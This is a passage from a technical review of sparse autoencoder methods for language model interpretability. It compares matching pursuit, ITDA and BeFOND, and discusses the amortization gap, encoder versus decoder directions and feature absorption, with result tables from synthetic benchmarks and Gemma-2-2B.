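This also suggests why the synthetic result did not carry over to Gemma. In the synthetic experiment, a strict error threshold discouraged merged atoms. On Gemma, the SAEs stopped with much more of the input unexplained, and one variant always made exactly 85 picks, so it was useful to save picks by merging atoms. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by tightening the threshold and measuring absorption.

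Training a matching pursuit SAE took about a day on one H100 GPU, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. It requires more computation, and the picks have to happen one after another, which GPUs handle poorly. Without a cap on the number of picks, training could take more than 100 hours. The variant with exactly 85 picks trained over three times faster than the adaptive one and reconstructed its inputs slightly better. Chanin did not consider the tests rigorous, but recommended against matching pursuit SAEs as a first choice for studying language models.

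### When crowding favours matching pursuit

A later experiment gives a reason not to dismiss the method. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench's 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions those features shared. The table gives the MCC between learned and true directions, averaged over three runs.

| SAE | 1,536 dimensions | 768 | 384 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
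| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

At 768 dimensions, matching pursuit comes last. When the dimensions drop from 768 to 256, the one-pass SAEs lose 0.19 to 0.25, while matching pursuit loses only 0.03 and ends well ahead. Its small loss agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier finding that the matching pursuit SAE recovers features less well as superposition grows. Iterative inference helps most where interference is worst, as the theory predicts. It is not known how crowded a real language model's features are, so the table cannot show which column applies to Gemma.

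### A dictionary of stored activations

It is also possible to build a dictionary with iterative inference and no gradient descent at all. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, use activation vectors from the language model as the atoms. The procedure is short:

1. Start with a few common activation vectors, scaled to length one.
2. Take a new activation vector and reconstruct it by pursuit from the current dictionary, using a fixed number of atoms.
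3. If the squared error exceeds a threshold τ, scale the new vector to length one and add it to the dictionary.
4. Continue through the training data, removing duplicates.

A lower τ gives a larger dictionary and smaller errors. Atoms never change after they enter the dictionary.

ITDA's advantage is speed. It reached its best performance after about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs it was compared with had trained on hundreds of millions. A dictionary for one layer of GPT-2 Small took about 8 minutes to build, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Once they had collected a million activations, Leask and colleagues also built dictionaries for the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card. At the time, the largest models with public SAEs had 27 billion parameters.

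On two Pythia models, ITDA preserved the model's predictions better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the available SAEs. Leask and colleagues suggest ITDA for cases where training SAEs is too expensive, but do not recommend it as a general replacement.

Its main weakness probably comes from the atoms. Each atom is a stored activation vector, which is a sum of many features, and no later step separates them. The prompt and token that produced an atom serve as its label, but this label can mislead because the atom mixes features. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, one atom came from the word "surprising" and responded to words of surprise. Another came from the word "a" but responded to offers of help with homework, which was the topic of its prompt. Leask and colleagues picked these examples by hand.

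Unlike SAE atoms, the labels can also be used to compare two models given the same text. The similarity score is the number of prompt-and-token pairs that both dictionaries contain, divided by the number that either contains. Leask and colleagues used this score to match the layers of separately trained copies of GPT-2. The matches were correct 88% of the time for the small model and 89% for the medium one. Linear CKA, a standard similarity measure, scored 69% and 61%. The closest competitor, which also describes activations relative to stored examples, scored 87% and 78%.

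ITDA is a useful extreme case for the amortization gap because it combines iterative inference with an unoptimized dictionary. It is still competitive with early SAEs, but it performs worse than TopK SAEs, which have a weaker encoder and a trained dictionary.

### BeFOND's binary latents

BeFOND, the method of Vafaii and colleagues, changes both how a model infers codes and how it learns atoms. Each latent zᵢ is either 1 (the feature is present) or 0 (absent). The activation vector is the sum of the present features' atoms plus Gaussian noise, and an atom's length gives the strength of its feature. For each input, BeFOND estimates a probability pᵢ that each feature is present. It does so by minimizing the free energy,

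average of ½‖x − Dz‖² + β·(distance of the probabilities from the prior),

where the average runs over codes drawn with the current probabilities, the noise has variance 1, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The prior holds the probabilities before seeing the input. This plays the role that the sparsity penalty has in ordinary sparse coding.

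If uᵢ is the log-odds of feature i, inference follows the equation

duᵢ/dt = dᵢ·x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ)pⱼ − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰),

where the sum runs over the other features and uᵢ⁰ is the prior log-odds. The first term is the match with the input, and the second sets how good a match has to be. The third lowers a feature's log-odds when overlapping features are already likely, which is explaining away. The last pulls the log-odds back towards the prior.

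Suppose two features have atoms of length 4 with a dot product of 12.8, each feature has a prior probability of 1%, β is 1, and the input is d₁. Without the third term, feature 1 would get a probability of 97%, and feature 2 would get 55% because its atom is similar to d₁. The third term accounts for feature 1 by subtracting about 12 from feature 2's log-odds, which lowers feature 2's probability to almost zero. The exact probability under the model is about 4%. The method is overconfident here because it treats the latents as independent given the input, so it can't represent that one feature or the other is active, but not both.

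The equation comes from the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the log-odds. This removes a factor of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) that an ordinary gradient would put on the right-hand side. For a latent with probability 0.1%, that factor is about 0.001, so with an ordinary gradient its log-odds would hardly change in response to strong evidence.

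In practice, BeFOND replaces the prior with its current estimate after each step, so the original prior counts once while the same input counts at every step. At the settings for the largest Gemma model, ten exact steps would weigh the evidence 6.7 times as heavily as ordinary Bayesian inference does. Vafaii and colleagues acknowledge that repeating one input adds no information. The final numbers are therefore better read as scores for choosing the best explanation than as calibrated probabilities. The paper's proof that iterative inference can beat every single-projection encoder assumes a fixed prior, so it does not cover this version.

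### The same learning rate for rare features

The second half of the method concerns the atoms. Consider a feature that is active on a fraction ρ of inputs and whose atom d should equal d*. Averaged over inputs, an ordinary gradient step moves the atom by

ηρ(d* − d),

because the atom gets an update only when the feature is active. In the synthetic benchmark, frequencies run from 0.4 down to 0.0005, so the atom of the rarest feature approaches its target 800 times more slowly than that of the most common one.

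BeFOND again uses the natural gradient. For a single feature, this divides the step by ρ, leaving η(d* − d) regardless of the feature's frequency. For many features, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix of how often each pair of latents is active together. Vafaii and colleagues prove that if this matrix matches the frequencies in the current batch, the error shrinks at the same rate in every direction. The match should be close in practice because BeFOND computes the matrix from its second-to-last estimates, which nearly equal the final ones once inference has settled.

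Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient. Under simplifying assumptions, Vafaii and colleagues show that Adam removes only part of the imbalance, leaving a ratio of at least √(ρ_max/ρ_min), which is 28 instead of 800 for the benchmark.

In a batch of 2,048 inputs, the rarest feature appears about once and the most common one about 800 times. Giving both atoms the same fractional correction speeds up learning of the rare atom, but its steps are much noisier because they are based on so few examples. The theorem also takes the codes as given, so it doesn't help with a feature that inference never detects.

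### What the ablations show

Vafaii and colleagues removed parts of BeFOND to see which ones matter, and found that explaining away, in which latents suppress each other, is essential when features are crowded. In the most crowded synthetic setting, with 256 dimensions, switching off all interaction between latents gave an MCC of 0.28. Restoring only the suppressing interactions raised it to 0.69. Restoring only the interactions by which latents support each other left it at 0.28 and activated nearly the whole dictionary. These runs used one random seed, but the difference is far too large to be noise.

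They then compared natural and ordinary gradients in the full-width setting, where the SAE has one latent for each of the 16,384 features. The version that used natural gradients for both inference and learning had an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. Neither version that used ordinary gradients for learning got that high in 100,000 updates. Each version had its own tuned settings, so the type of gradient may not explain the whole difference.

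The comparison with other SAEs in the same setting needs more care. In the table, Rare F1 is the detection score for the least frequent quarter of the features.

| SAE | MCC | F1 | Rare F1 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
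| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, improved training | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, improved training | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |

With ordinary training, half of the JumpReLU latents were dead. The improved training resets dead latents to point at unexplained parts of the input, lowers the learning rate near the end and uses a better sparsity target. These changes cut the MCC gap between JumpReLU and BeFOND from 0.42 to 0.04 without changing the one-pass encoder. Most of the apparent benefit of iterative inference in this table therefore came from keeping latents alive. BeFOND and matching pursuit both do this without special measures, probably because an atom that matches the residual can become active even after being inactive for a long time. BeFOND's remaining lead is clearest for rare features, where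 its F1 is 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the best improved SAE.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND and three other models on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and also tested Gemma Scope's public SAEs for that layer. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 524,288 latents.

| Model | Training tokens | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
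|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.743 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.748 |
| Mean-field | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.786 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.811 | 0.756 |

The RAVEL result is the most convincing. BeFOND leads BatchTopK on both the cause score (0.800 to 0.719) and the isolation score (0.854 to 0.776). The overall difference of 0.079 is about twenty times the minimum meaningful difference for this score in Chanin's study of benchmark reliability. BeFOND also leads on RAVEL at every dictionary size.

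BeFOND's probing advantage is small, at 0.015 for one latent and 0.003 for five. The best public SAE of any size, a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents, scored 0.781, only 0.008 below BeFOND. But BeFOND improved more with width. From 16,384 to 524,288 latents, its single-latent accuracy rose by 0.018, compared with about 0.006 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

The methods do not have equal L0. Each one-pass SAE uses the sparsity target that scored best, between 200 and 800 active latents, while the main results table lists no L0 for BeFOND. Sparsity affects these scores considerably. Among Gemma Scope's SAEs of this width, the RAVEL score rises from 0.61 with 22 active latents to 0.76 with 227.

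BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's single-latent accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number Gemma Scope used. But this count excludes the 500 million tokens that Vafaii and colleagues used to fit the whitening step, a linear map that gives the activations the same variance in every direction. With those tokens included, the complete 50-million-token run used about 15 times less data than Gemma Scope, rather than 160 times less. Whitening may also work with a smaller sample. All the newly trained models received whitened activations, so the comparison with BatchTopK and Matryoshka is fair on this point.

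### Iteration alone is not enough

The mean-field model is the most informative baseline in these tables. Like BeFOND, it infers its codes iteratively, with 20 steps per input, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. On Gemma, it did worse than both one-pass SAEs trained on the same data, in probing and on RAVEL, at every width. Iterative inference alone therefore cannot explain BeFOND's results.

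Iteration may still help, since on the full-width synthetic data the mean-field model clearly beat the one-pass SAEs with ordinary training. Its training on Gemma also looks unstable, so a better-trained version might have done better there. Vafaii and colleagues had to clip its gradients and skip batches with unusually high losses, and at the largest width its RAVEL scores varied about seven times as much between runs as BatchTopK's.

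When the number of inference steps is changed after training, BeFOND's probing accuracy peaks within the first few steps, while its RAVEL performance generally improves with more. If long inference caused the probing gain, accuracy should have kept rising. The probing gain therefore seems more likely to come from a better dictionary, while iteration probably plays a larger part in RAVEL. The ablations don't include the experiment that would settle this, which would combine an ordinary one-pass encoder with BeFOND's rule for updating the atoms.

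BeFOND's latents also differ in kind from an SAE's. For the Gemma tests, Vafaii and colleagues keep probabilities above 0.5 and set the rest to zero, so an active latent can only take values between 0.5 and 1. This may suit yes-or-no concepts, such as those in probing tests, but a feature whose strength varies widely would need several latents.

### Training time

On eight H200 GPUs, training BeFOND on one million tokens took 33 seconds with 16,384 latents and 989 seconds with 524,288. BatchTopK took 2.7 and 70 seconds. At the larger width, the full run of 50 million tokens would take about 14 hours with BeFOND and about one hour with BatchTopK.

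The inference steps may account for only part of the difference. With 20 inference steps, the mean-field model took 78 seconds at the larger width, barely longer than BatchTopK. It ran on different software, so the times are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that BeFOND spends much of its time on the dictionary update, which solves large systems of equations. A cheaper approximation of that update could make the method much faster.

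With the same computing time, BatchTopK could have trained on about 700 million tokens instead of 50 million. The extra data would probably not have been enough to match BeFOND on RAVEL, since Gemma Scope's SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens and still scored 0.07 lower.

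## Whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the errors

A code can be wrong because the encoder picked the wrong atoms or because the atoms point in the wrong directions. Replacing one part of an SAE while keeping the other can separate these causes. The encoder causes the errors if an optimizer does much better with the same dictionary, while the dictionary causes them if the optimizer improves only when it gets the true dictionary. The true dictionary is known only for synthetic data, so most of the clear evidence comes from synthetic experiments.

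### Swapping one part at a time

Barin-Pacela and colleagues made both replacements. Their data had between 50 and 10,000 features, and always fewer dimensions than features (47 for 100 features, for example). In the main tests, each input combined 10 features, with coefficients spread evenly between 0 and 1. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in a separate test on new combinations. A classifier then predicted from the code whether feature 1's coefficient was above 0.5.

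When given the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly at every size. Its MCC on familiar combinations was at least 0.95, and the classifier was right about 97% of the time on new combinations. The inputs therefore contained enough information to recover the features.

The team then froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and ran FISTA on them, starting from either zero or the encoder's code. After 100 steps, both starts gave the same result, as expected for a convex objective. For most SAEs, this result was hardly better than the encoder's code, and the MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for the encoder and both FISTA runs.

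Dictionary learning with FISTA, which alternates between inferring codes and updating the atoms, did much better on small problems, with an MCC of about 0.75 to 0.95. With up to 500 features, its codes gave 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe that reads the activation vector directly. At 1,000 features it also beat the probe, but it did worse than the probe on larger problems, and its MCC fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features.

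Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the dictionary. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between learned and true atoms was only 0.2 to 0.35, both for the SAEs and for dictionary learning with FISTA. The learned atoms had the right lengths but the wrong directions. If the team set the number of dimensions by the compressed sensing rule it uses elsewhere, there were about 125. In that many dimensions, the closest of 5,000 random directions to a given atom typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.3, so the learned dictionaries may have been no better than random ones.

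The failure at large sizes may be due to too little data. The team used 5,000 training inputs at every size, so each feature appeared about 100 times when there were 500 features, but only 5 times when there were 10,000. In a separate test with 100 features, dictionary learning's MCC rose from 0.5 to 0.98 when the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 inputs. The larger set again gave about 100 appearances per feature. With 10,000 atoms and 5,000 inputs, a dictionary could also store every training input as an atom. The experiment therefore doesn't show that dictionary learning with FISTA fails on large problems when it has enough data.

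More data was not enough to fix the SAEs. With 100 features, the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, even with as many as 100,000 inputs, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Two conclusions from one study

Barin-Pacela and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their abstract in the conference proceedings. They write that the amortization gap "dominates all other error sources" and that optimizing each code substantially improves results on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary. The main experiments in the full text contradict both claims, although an appendix reports that FISTA on frozen dictionaries consistently improved on the encoders. *Compositional Sparse OOD*, the page accompanying the team's code, attributes the SAEs' failure to wrong dictionary directions. The proceedings abstract may date from an earlier draft.

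Some of the conflict comes from how the term "amortization gap" is used. By definition, the gap includes only the error that disappears when FISTA replaces the encoder and uses the same SAE dictionary. The full text reports that the gap persists even when there are plenty of dimensions, because SAEs level off at an MCC of 0.2 to 0.5 while FISTA is nearly perfect. But FISTA uses the true dictionary in that comparison, so the difference includes the SAE dictionary's errors as well as the encoder's.

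The size of that part depends on the SAE. The table gives the MCC of the codes in two cases from the full text.

| SAE | Its own encoder | FISTA with the SAE's dictionary | FISTA with the true dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU, 5,000 features | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| TopK, 100 features | 0.35–0.45 | 0.87 | at least 0.95 |

For the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, better inference closes about a fifth of the distance to the best result, and only at the most favourable setting of the penalty λ. The dictionary accounts for the rest. For the TopK SAE, better inference closes most of the distance. The TopK numbers are only roughly comparable, because they come from separate experiments and the 0.87 is for new combinations, but the other diagnostics support the same conclusion. The TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half of the latents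 its encoder activated were correct. Nelson and colleagues found the same thing on their synthetic data, where orthogonal matching pursuit gave far more consistent codes than the encoder did with the same dictionaries.

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may also have been poor examples of their kind. In the smaller tests, they activated about 90% of their latents on every input. With 90 active latents in 47 dimensions, almost any dictionary can reconstruct the input, so minimizing reconstruction error does little to move the dictionary toward the true atoms. The sparsity penalty in SAE training was a thousand times weaker than the one used for FISTA. A stronger penalty might have produced better dictionaries with the same encoder.

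One-pass encoding during training could cause a bad dictionary. Replacing the encoder afterwards would then be too late to fix it, and both of the team's conclusions would be partly right. Dictionary learning with FISTA succeeds on small problems, which fits this explanation, but that method also updates its atoms differently. One-pass encoding also does not always lead to a bad dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test with 3,200 equally common features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the atoms. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. All four compute their scores with one linear map, so the difference must come from how they enforce sparsity and how they train.

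When some features were much more common than others, even TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The dictionary therefore has trouble learning rare features even when the encoder's form allows it to learn common ones.

### Familiar inputs and new combinations

An encoder can be perfect on inputs like those in its training set and still fail when familiar features occur together for the first time. In a small version of an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, three atoms of length one, d₁, d₂ and d₃, lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0. The training inputs combine d₁ with d₂, or d₂ with d₃, but never d₁ with d₃.

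A linear score that equals the coefficient h₁ on every input combining d₁ and d₂ must be 1 on d₁ and 0 on d₂. Since the three atoms add up to zero, it must be −1 on d₃, so the score is h₁ − h₃. If the task is to detect when h₁ is above 0.5, this score makes no errors in training, because features 1 and 3 never occur together there. On the new combination of features 1 and 3, feature 3 cancels some or all of feature 1's score. If both coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, and every error is a missed detection.

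The dictionary is correct in this example, and each input has only one nonnegative code with at most two active atoms. An optimizer can find that code whether or not that combination of atoms occurred in training.

A larger encoder doesn't solve this problem. In a similar setting with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. It then recovered the features almost perfectly on combinations from the training data, but it assigned every input with the new combination to one of the training pairs. The hidden layer removed the error due to the encoder's limited capacity, but not the error due to the new pair's absence from the training data.

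The amortization gap on a standard test set is therefore weak evidence about the gap on unusual inputs. How much this matters for language models is unknown. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark for natural text withholds known combinations of concepts.

### How good one projection can be

Replacing the encoder with an optimizer measures the encoder's total shortfall, but doesn't show how much of it comes from the kind of encoder used and how much from poor training. Separating the two requires comparing the trained encoder with the best possible encoder of the same kind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide something close to that best encoder for their synthetic benchmark, SynthSAEBench.

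They trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using two million activation vectors with the true labels. Each probe projects the activation vector onto one direction and compares the result with a threshold, which is also how a JumpReLU latent works. The probes averaged 0.980 precision and 0.968 recall, for an F1 of 0.974. The best SAE in their study reached an F1 of about 0.88.

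An ordinary one-pass encoder can therefore detect these features much better than the SAEs do, given the right weights. Its limited capacity explains at most the gap between 0.974 and 1, so most of the SAEs' shortfall comes from training. Some of that shortfall may come from the training objective rather than poor optimization, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct their input, without labels. The probes' thresholds were also tuned separately for each feature to maximize F1, whereas an SAE's thresholds all depend on a single sparsity setting. Raising L0 increased the SAEs' recall but lowered their precision.

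Later results support this interpretation. The SAE that Claude improved matched the probes' F1 mainly because of changes to its training, although it also used one extra correction step. Better training alone also removed most of the difference between JumpReLU and BeFOND.

One projection could recover much less of the code on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' hardest data. By the same compressed sensing rule, 10,000 features with 10 active at once occupy about 139 dimensions. If the encoder's rows are the true atoms, the interference on each latent has a standard deviation of about 0.155, while the active coefficients lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A threshold of roughly 0.58, high enough to admit only about one absent feature per input, would find only about four of the ten active ones. FISTA recovers nearly all of the code, so the encoder's form is a serious limit here, even with a perfect dictionary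 and ideal training.

SynthSAEBench is easier for a single projection because it has more dimensions (768) and most active features have similar strengths. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary more, every SAE's dictionary improved, as measured by MCC, but its F1 fell. They suggest that strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard for the encoder to distinguish from interference.

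### What a narrow dictionary cannot fix

On SynthSAEBench, even perfect codes would not produce a perfect dictionary, because the SAEs have 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes training a decoder of the same width directly on the true coefficients. Its directions reached an MCC of about 0.87, not far above the 0.84 of the SAE that Claude improved.

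The missing features cause this error. When a feature has no atom of its own, training moves the atoms of features that occur with it towards its direction, because this lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose that the dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for four breeds, that each breed is present on a quarter of the inputs about dogs, and that all five features are perpendicular and equally strong. The best atom for "dog" is then

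d_dog + ¼(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄),

where d₁ to d₄ are the breeds' directions. Its cosine similarity with the true "dog" direction is 0.89, even though the code for "dog" is correct on every input. Neither a better encoder nor more training removes this error. It would take a wider dictionary or a different objective.

The improved SAE matched the probes at detecting features, but its atoms were still noticeably wrong. F1 and MCC have to be read separately because F1 mainly reflects the encoder, while MCC mainly reflects the dictionary.

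### Probing language models

The true dictionary is unknown for real activations, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a classifier on each method's codes for eight text classification tasks. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, and layer 4 of Pythia-70M, with 2,048.

| Input to the classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from dictionary learning with FISTA | 95.79% | 92.38% |
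| SAE codes (TopK on Gemma) | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, dictionary learning with FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. The standard errors on the averages are about 0.05 points, so this is unlikely to be chance. Dictionary learning beat raw activations by only 0.17 points. The differences on Pythia are also below 0.2 points, and the SAEs there were trained on 50,000 tokens, while SAEs are typically trained on hundreds of millions.

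The SAE's failure to beat raw activations agrees with earlier work. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni (2025) found that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve the set's performance.

These results show that iterative inference is feasible at this size, but they don't show whether the encoder or the dictionary causes the SAE's errors, because dictionary learning with FISTA changes both the codes and the atoms. Running FISTA on the TopK SAE's own dictionary would have separated the two causes. The closest existing tests measure reconstruction. DeepMind recovered more of the model's loss by optimizing the codes while keeping the dictionary fixed, though the gain was small on newer SAEs.

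Probing is also poorly suited to finding encoder errors. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and compared their probing scores with their true quality. On tasks that combined several features, accuracy with 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the dictionary's MCC, but only 0.51 with F1. Chanin explains that the classifier can set its own threshold for each latent and so ignore weak false activations that would count against the encoder. On single features, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so an SAE can have near-perfect probing scores even when its atoms are clearly wrong.

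Another test in the same suite, spurious correlation removal, failed more badly. Chanin built an ideal SAE with the true atoms and coefficients, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored it. The low score of Nelson and colleagues' five-round encoder on this test is therefore weak evidence against the encoder.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests how much the usual scores depend on learning. The experiments use SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One version fixes its decoder at random directions, and another fixes its encoder directions. A third lets each atom move but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

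| SAE | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder restricted | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The scores on single-latent probing were even closer. With 225 active latents, a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.70 whether its decoder was trained or frozen, and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. Guessing would give 0.50. The study attributes such scores partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

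Probing examines only the codes, however, so its score barely depends on the decoder. With the decoder frozen, the encoder can still learn directions that detect real concepts, so an unchanged probing score doesn't mean that the SAE learned nothing. Freezing the encoder is a more informative comparison for probing. That score was 0.65, so training the encoder added only 0.05.

The restricted decoder is also only partly random, because its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets training turn each atom by up to 37 degrees from its starting direction. That is enough to give the atom a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. The best of 73,728 random atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature. The restricted atoms could therefore align with the model's features much more closely than random ones, so their strong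 results do not show that random directions are enough.

With a fully frozen decoder, explained variance falls by 0.27 and the RAVEL score by at least 0.10. Both measures use the decoder, so random decoder directions affect them. The study's untested explanation is that the encoder mostly learns to select useful combinations from a large random dictionary. If so, a trained encoder can partly make up for wrong atoms, and a good reconstruction or a successful edit is not enough to show that the encoder or the decoder has found the model's features.

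## Why encoder and decoder directions differ

Each latent in an SAE has two directions. The encoder row determines which activation vectors turn the latent on, and the decoder column, or atom, is the vector that the latent then adds to the reconstruction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder row as reading from the model's activations and the decoder column as writing into them.

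Encoder and decoder directions usually differ in trained SAEs. Part of the difference is useful because the encoder, unlike the decoder, has to avoid interference from overlapping atoms. But the same kind of difference appears when an SAE has learned the wrong atoms.

### The best readout of a feature

Suppose that the features are independent, that feature i's coefficient has variance vᵢ, and that the mean activation has been subtracted. We want the direction w whose score w·x is closest to hᵢ on average, in squared error. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives

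Σw = Cov(x, hᵢ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Only the term hᵢdᵢ in x varies together with hᵢ, so the right-hand side is vᵢdᵢ, and therefore

w = vᵢΣ⁻¹dᵢ.

The decoder should use dᵢ itself. The encoder needs Σ⁻¹dᵢ, which gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot.

For example, if two features have variance 1 and the atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the covariance matrix Σ has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and Σ⁻¹d₁ is (1, −0.75). This direction has a cosine of only 0.8 with d₁, but it is perpendicular to d₂, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. An encoder that uses it gets h₁, whatever the value of h₂, while a tied encoder would use d₁ and get h₁ + 0.6h₂.

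Noise makes the best direction depend on how much the other feature varies. If we add noise of variance 1 in every direction and give feature 2 a variance of v, the best direction for feature 1 is proportional to

d₁ − 0.6·v/(1 + v)·d₂.

The encoder direction has a cosine of 0.96 with d₁ when v = 1 and 0.84 when v = 9. If feature 2 is rare or weak, v is small and the encoder direction stays close to d₁.

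An atom's encoder and decoder directions can be the same even in superposition. For example, three atoms in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, with equal variances, give a covariance matrix of 1.5 times the identity, so the best readout of each atom is the atom itself. The directions differ when the atoms are spread unevenly. In a dictionary made up of the three axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3, the best readout of d₁ is (1, −0.2, −0.2), which is also the direction ALISTA computes. The formula covers only linear estimates. A ReLU or TopK removes some interference, so the best encoder for an SAE can have somewhat different rows.

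Conversely, multiplying an encoder direction by Σ gives back the atom. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.75) is (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues introduced this conversion in 2014 for brain imaging, where a classifier can give weight to a region only because it helps cancel noise. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses the conversion to turn a classifier's weights into a physiologically meaningful pattern. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply the argument to SAEs. They do not expect encoder directions to represent features cleanly, and they take the decoder directions as the learned features.

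*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also calls the mismatch natural and benign. It reports that latents with more similar decoder directions tend to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found a more harmful mismatch in feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate because a more specific latent already represents its feature.

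They reproduced this in a toy model with four perpendicular features of strength 1 in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all of them. Chanin and colleagues then allowed one of the rarer features, g, to be active only together with the common one, f. For example, f could be "starts with S" and g the word "short". The SAE now learned these directions, up to scale:

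| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General | f − g | f |
| Specific | g | f + g |

When the input contains only f, only the general latent fires. When the input is f + g, the general latent's score is 1 − 1 = 0, and the specific latent reconstructs both features alone. The reconstruction is perfect, but anyone using the general latent to detect f would miss it whenever g is also present.

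Chanin and colleagues proved that this solution lowers the L1 penalty. In their proof, a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The encoder rows are f − δg and g, and the atoms are f and g + δf. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ. On f + g, the two latents have activations of 1 − δ and 1, so their sum falls steadily from 2 to 1 as absorption increases. The second atom's length grows above 1, which makes the penalty lower than it would be in an SAE with fixed-length atoms. With unit-length atoms, absorption still lowers the sum, but only from 2 to 1.41.

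The sparsity penalty caused this absorption, not the limits of one-pass encoding, by making the wrong dictionary cheaper than the right one.

Two variations on the toy model produced partial absorption, in which the general latent fires too weakly. The table combines results from the paper and a blog post on the same experiments, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*.

| Toy model | Strength of f | Strength of g | General latent | Specific latent |
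|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Fixed strengths | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.42 |
| f varies in strength | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| f varies in strength | 0.9 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
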